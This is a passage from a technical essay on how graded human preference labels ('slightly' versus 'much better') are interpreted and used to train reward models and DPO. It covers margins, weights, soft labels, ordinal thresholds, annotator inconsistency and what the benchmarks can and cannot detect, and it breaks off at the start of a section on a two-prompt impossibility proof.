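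Agresti then estimated the spacing from the data. A strong preference now counted only about 1.6 times as much as a mild one, but the model fitted no better than the one with equal steps. Three hundred judgements were too few to distinguish these very different scales. A developer who codes "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3 is therefore choosing a ratio that may differ from the one the annotators had in mind.

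A different model in the same paper treats each grade as a range. It extends Rao and Kupper's threshold model of ties by adding a threshold for each grade. On its log-odds scale, secretaries reported a mild preference for perceived differences between 0.37 and 0.83, and a moderate one between 0.83 and 2.40. The moderate range was more than three times as wide, so two pairs graded moderate could differ more from each other than a pair graded mild differs from one graded no preference.

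### Grades as confidence

If grades reflect confidence, people should repeat their "much better" choices more reliably than their "slightly better" ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to questions from their ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

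| First grade | Same answer preferred on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the test is too small to establish it. If both grades were equally repeatable and all 75 judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide about a fifth of the time. The judgements came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The scoring also favours "much better", because a "much better" label that moves one step towards the middle of the scale still counts as repeating the choice, while a "slightly better" label becomes "about the same" and counts as a failure.

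Even a clearer result wouldn't prove that grades measure confidence. Large differences are easier to notice, so people would probably repeat their "much better" choices more often even if the grades measured only the size of the difference. To separate size from confidence, researchers would need to ask annotators a second question about how sure they were.

Because the "slightly better" labels were inconsistent, the team kept only the "much better" pairs for its main experiments, which cut the number of preferences from 673 to 291. This makes sense if "slightly" means "I'm not sure", but if it means "a small but definite improvement", the filter discards good evidence about small differences.

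Some researchers use "preference strength" to mean something closer to decisiveness, which they infer without asking annotators for a grade. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward gap by a sensitivity, which can vary from one judgement to the next and determines how consistently the better answer wins at a given gap. With a reward gap of 1, the better answer wins 95% of the time if the sensitivity is 3, but 62% of the time if it is 0.5. Because the choice depends on the product of gap and sensitivity, a single label isn't enough to distinguish a small gap with high sensitivity from a large gap with low sensitivity. *MixDPO* therefore estimates a distribution of sensitivities across the whole dataset.

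### Grades as estimates of agreement

Liu and colleagues convert each label to a number, with 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for "same", 0.25 for "A is slightly worse" and 0 for "A is worse". They assume that, for any pair, the expected label equals the share of the population that prefers A.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If annotators can only pick a winner, 80% should pick A. If they can also choose "same", the assumption holds as long as the labels average 0.8. For that, 60% could choose A and 40% "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With five options, 80% could choose "slightly better" and 20% "better", which also averages 0.8. Individual labels can be far off as long as the errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197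 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

For binary preferences, the assumption requires little more than a representative sample of annotators. For grades, it also depends on how people use the words. In the case of the spelling fix, suppose 98% of people prefer the corrected answer, and everyone, including the other 2%, considers the difference slight. The average label is 0.98 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.74, although the true share is 0.98. More annotators wouldn't help, because the error comes from annotators using the scale to rate the size of the difference.

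Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. The definition removes the ambiguity, but it also changes the task from judging the answers to predicting what other people would choose.

That change could harm factual quality. If three quarters of the public would prefer the polished answer with the dangerous dose, a pharmacist who followed the instruction would have to mark it "slightly better". A corrected typo, which nearly everyone prefers, would get the top grade. A developer could reduce the dosage problem by defining the population as pharmacists, or as people who have checked the dose. The typo would still get the top grade, because the share of people who prefer an answer doesn't measure how serious an error is.

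### Response time and annotator agreement

Asking for a grade adds work, so some researchers have looked for signs of how strong a preference is in data they already have. One possible sign is response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Kaufmann and colleagues designed the training method ResponseRank to use such signals.

Raw response time is a poor measure of how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, because some annotators read faster than others and some answers are longer. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups, such as the judgements of one annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order in its reward gaps, with the widest gap for the fastest choice. It does this with the Plackett-Luce model, applied to comparisons instead of answers. A fixed value of zero at the bottom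 of each ranking encourages the model to score every chosen answer above the rejected one. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data, but the researchers had generated the response times to depend on preference strength.

The method was less successful with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged answers to 5,323 prompts. Four annotators judged each pair of answers and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers trained reward models with different signals of preference strength and tested them on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

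Response time performed poorly, and worse than the stated grades. Using the grades raised the benchmark score by only 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's procedure obscured the signal in response times. Annotators also spent time grading their preference, judging separate qualities such as truthfulness and giving reasons. Simpler tasks might give better results, but fact-checking creates another problem. An annotator who spends ten minutes looking up a dose may end up with a very strong preference, while one who likes a response's confident tone may decide in 20 seconds. A method that treats fast choices as strong preferences would give more weight to the second annotator.

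Stated grades may still be meaningful despite their weak result. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that self-reported strength is noisy, and that their method can learn only from groups containing both grades, which were harder to form because one grade was more common than the other.

Agreement did better, allowing the reward model to match ordinary training on the benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs, but it is expensive because each pair needed four annotators. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to label more pairs once each. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of the share of people who prefer an answer. If the true share is 75%, a panel of four will still be unanimous about 32% of the time. Agreement also has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' definition, since an answer with a wrong dose gets the strongest possible label if all four annotators miss the error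 and prefer that answer.

### Labels that people make up on the spot

All three readings assume that the annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on decades of survey research, including political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They call some labels "non-attitudes", given only because the task requires an answer, and others "constructed preferences", which people assemble from whatever comes to mind at that moment.

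Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100, so it bears only indirectly on graded comparisons. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, they looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

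The researchers classified 44 of these inconsistencies in which both scores were for exactly the same prompt and reply. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. Those percentages describe only cases already selected as inconsistent. In about 80% of the original 683 pairs, the scores were less than 15 points apart.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

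Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined result more lenient rather than averaging out.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for the full 18.6%. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Consistency also doesn't make the stricter verdicts right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

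In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. On four of each person's trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to detect 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The explanation page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

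This is stronger evidence against annotators' explanations than against their choices. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. Wu found that some explanations still matched the original choice, which suggests that those participants kept part of their original judgement. But the Lucifer example is a warning for developers who ask annotators to justify a grade, because an annotator can give a fluent reason that mentions accuracy without having checked the facts.

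Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless annotators don't explain the inconsistencies, because the problem persisted among people who passed attention checks. They accept that better statistical models, such as ones that estimate each annotator's reliability, could help with some labels. If a person prefers A in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to treat that as a weak preference. But the researchers worry that the same model would treat a meaningless label as a weak preference too.

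They also concede that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in the data developers use. Factual questions may also be a partial exception, because an annotator with no prior opinion about paracetamol can look up the limit, and someone else who looks it up should reach the same verdict. The risk is greater when annotators judge an answer's accuracy by how it sounds.

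The last objection is that testing every label for stability would be too expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a small set of repeated items would be enough to reveal a problem. In a collection of 10,000 comparisons, for example, repeating 200 "slightly better" pairs and 200 "much better" pairs would add 4% to the number of judgements. This would show, to within about seven percentage points, how often annotators repeat each kind of choice.

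## Training a reward model on graded comparisons

The plain Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), doesn't use the grade, so a reward model learns the same thing from "slightly better" as from "much better". Developers have added the grade in four main ways. Each replaces the annotator's words with numbers, based on a different assumption about what those words mean.

### Margins

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the reward gap:

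loss = log(1 + e^(−(gap − m)))

According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta experimented with margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A margin of 3 moves the loss curve three points to the right, so a reward gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 would without the margin. The assumption is that a stronger grade calls for a wider gap. The margin sets no upper limit on the gap, so even for a pair graded "slightly better", a gap of 10 gives a lower loss than a gap of 2.

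*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) connects this kind of formula to a model of choice. If an annotator perceives the true gap plus random noise, the formula uses the probability that the perceived advantage exceeds the margin. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, that probability is 11.9% for the better answer and 1.8% for the other. In the remaining 86.3% of cases, neither advantage exceeds the margin. The formula doesn't cover what the annotator would report in those cases, so although it pushes scores apart, it isn't a full model of how people grade.

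With margins, the reward gap also no longer matches the share of people who prefer an answer. Suppose 73.1% of annotators choose A, the rest choose B, and all of them call their choice "significantly better". Training without a margin produces a gap of 1, which correctly corresponds to 73.1%. Training with a margin of 3 produces a gap of about 3.5, which would normally correspond to 97%.

Meta used the grades more coarsely for Llama 3, merging the top two levels and discarding pairs graded at the lower two, as Liu and colleagues report. The remaining pairs all had the same grade, so a margin based on the grade would be the same for every pair. Discarding the lower-graded pairs avoids training the reward model to separate two nearly equal answers, but it also removes any pair in which an annotator found a small factual error and accurately called the difference slight.

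### Weights

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the number outside the logarithm:

loss = w × log(1 + e^(−gap))

The weight, w, is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a pair graded "much better" counts as though it appeared three times in the dataset. This weighting treats strong preferences as more important to get right, but it doesn't specify how far apart the scores should be. If everyone in the 73.1% example gives the same grade, the gap between the scores still settles at 1, whichever grade that is.

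Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the weights: a model should learn more from pairs of answers known to differ greatly, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight. The second reason treats the grade as a sign of confidence, so it would justify the weights even if "much better" did not indicate a larger difference in quality.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability, p:

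loss = −p × log P(chosen wins) − (1 − p) × log P(rejected wins)

Apple used soft labels for its foundation language models. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades. Liu and colleagues use the same loss and assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the answer.

Each soft label p has a target reward gap, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The four values above correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the gap is wider than its target, training narrows it, which neither a margin nor a weight can do.

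### Learned thresholds

With margins, weights and soft labels, the developer picks the numbers by hand. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, estimates them from the data. It is the approach behind Agresti's threshold model of the typewriter-ribbon experiment, and Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models. They assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus noise, then reports the grade whose range contains the result. For a threshold t, the probability that the perceived difference falls below it is:

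P(below t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − gap)))

The probability of a grade is this value at the grade's upper threshold minus this value at its lower threshold. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator gave. The table below uses five grades, separated by four thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a gap of 1 in favour of A. The last column gives the pull on the gap, which is how strongly the label would widen it (positive) or narrow it (negative).

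| Annotator's grade | Range of perceived difference | Probability | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −2 | 0.047 | −0.953 |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 0.135 | −0.770 |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 | −0.440 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.354 | 0.109 |
| A much better | Above 2 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The label "A slightly better" has a target score gap of 1.25, the middle of its range, so training on it would narrow a gap of 3. The range for "A much better" has no upper limit.

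When the thresholds are learned, training could inflate the rewards and thresholds forever, because once every gap falls in the right range, doubling all of them together lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on the squared thresholds to prevent it.

They also test a symmetric version, in which the thresholds for A mirror those for B. A and B are positions on the annotator's screen, so separate thresholds are useful mainly if order affects the grades. It might, since the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons in the HelpSteer2-Preference data and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

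A simpler variant, the all-threshold loss, treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and sums the losses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead applies an ordinal scale to single answers, using a reward model that gives a probability for each possible rating.

### How the losses treat the same labels

The next table shows the pull from a single "much better" label in favour of A at three reward gaps. At −3 the model ranks the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, at 1 the order is right, and at 3 it is right by a wide margin.

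| Loss | Gap of −3 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.858 | 0.807 | 0.142 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.219 | −0.003 |
| Ordinal, top threshold of 2 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have nearly the same effect. At a gap of −3, the weight pulls almost three times as hard as the margin, whose pull can never exceed 1. At a gap of 3, the margin pulls harder. Weighting therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes, while a margin keeps widening gaps that are already in the right direction. The soft label pulls slightly less than the plain loss at every gap. With a soft label of 0.65, for "negligibly better", the pull at a gap of 1 is −0.081, which narrows the gap towards 0.62.

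Wang and colleagues see the margin's behaviour as a weakness. With a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the loss is 2.127 even though the model ranks the pair correctly, and they suggest that this could lead the model away from correct predictions. That pair alone can't do this, because training on it still favours the right answer. Any harm would have to come from other pairs that share the same features.

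The losses differ more when annotators disagree. Suppose 100 people compare the two paracetamol answers. Seventy miss the wrong dose in the polished answer, A, and call it "slightly better". Thirty notice the error and call the plain answer, B, "much better". The gap at which training would settle depends on the loss. This example uses margins and weights of 1 and 3, soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95, and the thresholds above.

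| Loss | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.85 |
| Margin | 1.31 |
| Weight | −0.25 |
| Soft label | 0.16 |
| Ordinal | 0.31 |

Only the weighted loss puts the correct answer ahead, because 30 votes with a weight of 3 count as 90, against 70 for the other side. The margin increases the dangerous answer's lead, even though the people who rejected it had the stronger preference. Their labels already had close to their maximum effect on training, so a larger margin could add little, while the majority's small margin could add more.

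Weighting that lets a minority with strong preferences overturn a majority is an advantage only if the minority knows more. Thirty annotators who hate bullet points could overturn a majority in the same way. With only one label per pair, the reward model would also have to detect such a pattern across similar pairs.

### Results with human grades

Wang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same data. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 graded pairs. With each loss, they trained one reward model from the base model and another from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, and its overall result is the average across four categories.

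| Loss | From the base model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before this extra training, so only the weighted loss improved on it.

The gain from weighting could be noise. Each figure is the best of up to 12, because the team tried three learning rates and used RewardBench scores to choose among up to four saved versions of the model. The plain loss did best at the highest learning rate tried, so an even higher one might have helped it. If the plain and weighted models' mistakes were independent, a difference of 1.2 points would be less than two standard errors. Testing both models on the same questions probably reduces that uncertainty, but the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Weighting came out ahead from both starting points, which is some evidence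 that the effect is real.

For models trained from the base model, weighting improved scores on Chat-Hard, which contrasts good answers with great ones, and on Safety. The plain loss did best on Reasoning, where right and wrong answers are clearest because the category pairs correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It scored 97.9, against 96.0 for the weighted loss and 94.8 for the margin loss.

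Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Three to five people graded each pair, and the rounded average of the three most similar grades became the label. The team dropped pairs whose three grades differed by more than two points or averaged to zero. Keeping the pairs with widely differing grades lowered the best score in the table from 93.7 to 92.7. Because the labels are averages, a final grade of "better" could come from three people who all said "better", or from three who said "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

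Khorasani and colleagues tested whether slight preferences are less reliable. Using HelpSteer3, a larger dataset from NVIDIA, they set aside one annotator's grade for a pair and kept the case if all the others agreed on the winner. That annotator agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when the others' average preference strength was low, and 100% of the time when it was medium or high.

The direction fits, but the perfect score may result from data cleaning. If HelpSteer3 used the same filter as HelpSteer2-Preference, it would have removed any pair where one annotator contradicted two others who both said "better" or "much better", because the ratings would be too far apart.

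### Results with simulated grades

Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from grades, but they simulated the grades instead of collecting them from people. They used a strong reward model to estimate the share of people who would prefer each answer in about 80,000 existing preference pairs. They converted these estimates into labels with two, three or five levels, then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, five times on each kind of label.

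| Label | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The difference between binary and graded labels was far larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of about 0.1 to 1.1 points). But on new pairs from the training dataset, the gains were less than half a point, about the size of that variation.

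Graded labels help because they are less random. Suppose the true share is 60%. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.6, so its variance is 0.24. With three levels, the label is 0.5 four times out of five and 1 the rest of the time, which keeps the average at 0.6 but lowers the variance to 0.04. The experiment's five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1) reduce the variance to 0.02. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding a middle option, as it did in the experiment.

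Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so two kinds of label with the same average have the same expected loss. Their theorem shows that finer labels with the same average as binary labels do not increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. The guarantee on how well the model does on new data is therefore at least as tight as with binary labels.

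Both the proof and the experiment depend on the labels having the right average, which the simulation guaranteed. If human annotators instead grade the size of the difference between two responses, the average is wrong, and finer labels only reduce the noise around it.

The team also varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the total number of pairs at 32,768. They conclude that a certain proportion of ties improves training, but the accuracy figures don't show a consistent pattern.

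| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, and the standard deviations reached 1.8 points. Training only on ties fails because the model can satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score.

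Ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the score gaps. With 25% ties, the loss measured against the estimated shares fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A tie pulls the two scores together, so including some ties kept the model from becoming severely overconfident. Accuracy barely reflects this, because a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 1 or 20.

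### Results with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordinal losses with the margin, weighted and soft-label losses. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which makes six combinations, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark of better and worse answers. Averaging their results over the six combinations gives these scores:

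| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighted | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric ordinal loss had the highest average on both benchmarks and came first in seven of the 12 comparisons. But the weighted loss beat it by 2.1 points on RewardBench with Mistral-7B trained on HelpSteer2, and the soft label beat it by 3.9 points with Zephyr-7B.

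These leads may be no larger than the variation between training runs. The team used one random seed throughout. The symmetric version differs from the one with separate thresholds by only three parameters out of billions, yet their average RewardBench scores are 3.4 points apart. Either those three parameters matter a lot, perhaps by making training less stable, or scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the loss.

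Their test of altered grades points to the same problem. They moved a growing share of the training grades one level up or down at random, then retrained the symmetric model on Llama.

| Grades moved by one level | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 84.6% |

Damaging every grade gave a slightly higher score than damaging none, and damaging three quarters of them gave the lowest score. That order is hard to explain except by chance, which suggests that scores can differ by three or four points without any real change in the method.

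A simple explanation for the result is that moving a grade by one level never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" can become "about the same", but not "slightly worse". The model therefore kept most of the information about which answer won, which is all the benchmark tests. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of the labels with completely random ones, many of which did reverse the winner, the score fell to 75.7%. They attribute the result with one-level moves to the thresholds, which they say absorb systematic errors in grading. But each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so there was little systematic error to absorb.

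The main comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so we can't tell from it whether using the grades works better than ignoring them. A separate test, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, did include it. The plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the symmetric ordinal model made 282, which is a large difference but comes from a single pair of models. Afsharrad and colleagues also planned eight passes through the data, although Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass made their Bradley-Terry models overfit. Afsharrad's team chose which version to keep by its accuracy on separate validation pairs, which should limit overfitting but may not eliminate it.

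### Grades in direct preference optimization

Developers can use the same methods to train on grades with DPO. DPO's score for an answer is the change in its log-probability times a constant, β. Replacing the reward model's score with this one turns any of the four losses into a DPO loss. Afsharrad and colleagues write out the ordinal version but leave testing it to future work. In 2024, Afra Amini and colleagues introduced a margin version, DPO with an offset (ODPO).

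Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three kinds of DPO, and the results were almost the same. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rates were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% with a margin and 41.0% with a weight, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the three scores were between 52.6 and 52.9. They describe the weighted version as the best and take this as support for modelling preference strength, but the differences are too small to support either conclusion.

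The team set β to 0.001 for that run, which may explain why the margin did so little. At that value, a reward gap of 1 requires the two answers' log-probabilities to change by amounts that differ by 1,000, far more than light training is likely to produce in answers of a few hundred words. The gaps probably stayed near 0, where margins of 1, 2 and 3 produce pulls of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so the strongest grade counted only 1.3 times as much as the weakest.

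Khorasani and colleagues argue that a margin should be combined with a measure of uncertainty, because some prompts are vaguer than others and produce less reliable preferences. They give each prompt a scale, q, with larger values for less certain prompts, and test two ways to use it:

score = gap / q − m

score = (gap − m) / q

Suppose the gap is 4, the margin is 3 and the scale is 2. The first formula gives −1, because uncertainty raises the required gap to 6. The second gives 0.5, because the required gap is still 3. In the second formula, the scale only reduces the penalty for missing the required gap.

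Finding q is difficult because choices alone can't separate it from the gap, as with the sensitivity in *MixDPO*. Known margins can separate the two, but only if they don't sum consistently across pairs. For example, suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 3. In the second formula, adding the scores for the first two pairs and subtracting the third cancels the gaps and leaves 1/q. If A beat C by 2 instead, the terms containing q would cancel too, and q could have any value.

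Hardly any real prompts have enough comparisons for this. Khorasani and colleagues found that none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 met the condition. They therefore trained a small network to estimate the scale from features of the prompt, using the errors of five preliminary models, each tested on prompts it had not seen. They acknowledge that the estimate may reflect vague prompts, hard tasks or mistakes by those models.

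Two Llama models were trained on HelpSteer3, and a separate reward model compared their answers to 800 prompts with those of models trained with plain DPO. A score of 50% means no difference, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | 1-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
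| Margins and prompt scale, second formula | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| Margins, prompt scale and length adjustment | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

Fixed margins are the simplest test of what the grades add. They made no clear difference to the smaller model and gave the larger one a modest lead. SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for answer length but uses no grades, did better than fixed margins on the larger model. With the length adjustment, margins and the same scale for every prompt, the larger model won 56.6% of the time. Using the learned scale instead raised this to 65.3%.

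The full method also did better than plain DPO on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. After a correction for length, it won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, while plain DPO won 16.4%. The team trained all of these models with one random seed, and the confidence intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test prompts, not from retraining the models.

### What the benchmarks can detect

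RewardBench and RM-Bench measure only whether the better answer gets the higher score. Suppose two reward models rank every pair correctly, but one gives a gap of 4 when the worse answer contains a dangerous dose and 0.2 when it contains a typo, while the other does the reverse. Both would score 100%, but they would have very different effects in reinforcement learning, because the size of the reward affects how strongly the assistant learns to avoid each mistake. Better accuracy on these benchmarks shows that grades helped the reward model identify the better answer, which is only an indirect benefit of recording how much better it was.

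Afsharrad and colleagues tested the size of the gap by measuring how well each model predicted the grades of 448 new pairs on a seven-step scale. For the models that don't predict grades, the team fitted thresholds to their scores after training.

| Loss | Exact grade | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% |

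The ordinal model easily outperformed the other three, but those three performed poorly. About 22% of pairs in the full dataset have a final grade of zero, and another 33% are one step away. If the test pairs are similar, guessing "no difference" every time would outperform all three, with about 22% exactly right and 55% within one step. One likely reason for their poor results is that the team fitted the thresholds to scores on the training pairs, where the gaps may be wider than on new pairs. On the training pairs, the margin model came within one step 77.8% of the time. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs would have made the comparison fairer.

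When the ordinal model preferred the wrong answer on RewardBench, the average gap between its scores was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83 for the plain model. This doesn't establish that its mistakes were milder, because the two models' scores are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while the plain model's can grow freely, so the plain model's gaps may be much larger even when it prefers the right answer. Dividing each model's average gap on wrong answers by its typical gap would show whether the ordinal model's mistakes were less serious.

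A reward model might predict grades perfectly without tracking factual quality. In the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines' example of a "much better" pair, the losing answer uses capital letters where the user asked for lower case and also gets facts about respiration wrong. A model could learn to predict that grade from either fault. To tell which, researchers would need pairs that differ only in a single false statement. They would have to establish how serious each error is in advance, then check whether the reward gap grows with the seriousness of the error.

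## Whether the direction of a preference shows how much it matters

A single network produces an assistant's answers to every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. To decide whether the change is worth making, a developer needs to know how much each answer matters, but a binary preference shows only which of two answers the labeler preferred. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that collecting more binary preferences can't solve the problem.

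### Two models and two prompts

Their argument starts from the claim that training involves tradeoffs between prompts. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer, because some labels are mistaken and the loss on those should rise. Still, conflicts between prompts are hard to avoid when developers limit how far the assistant can move from its starting point. If training could produce the best answer to every prompt, there would be no tradeoffs, and knowing the order of the answers would be enough.

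Binary labels record every improvement as one win. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, two models differ on three prompts. On one prompt, the first model avoids a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer. On the other two, the second model has better spelling and style, worth 0.2 units per prompt. The second model wins two prompts out of three, but the first is better overall by 99.6 units.

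Adding up the units in this way relies on a standard result in decision theory. Suppose a developer's preferences among whole models are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two models with the same third one doesn't change which of the two the developer prefers. Then each answer has a value such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose some training method always finds the best available model from binary labels.

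1. Two models are available, and they differ only on a question about drug doses and a request for a cover letter. The careful model gives the better answer about doses, and the polished model writes the better letter.
2. A hospital and a recruitment agency each want the better model. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt. But the hospital cares more about doses and prefers the careful model, while the agency cares more about letters and prefers the polished one.
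3. Because they agree on every comparison, their binary labels are identical, however many they collect.
4. The method receives the same data from both, so it picks the same model for both, and either the hospital or the agency gets the wrong one.

Whitfill and Slocum's proof applies to any two sets of preferences that differ in this way, not just the hospital's and the agency's. Picking a model at random doesn't help, since either the hospital or the agency would get the wrong model at least half the time.

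The theorem rules out a guarantee, but results can still be good in most cases. If improvements are usually similar in value, the model that wins on more prompts will usually be better.

### How far the proof reaches

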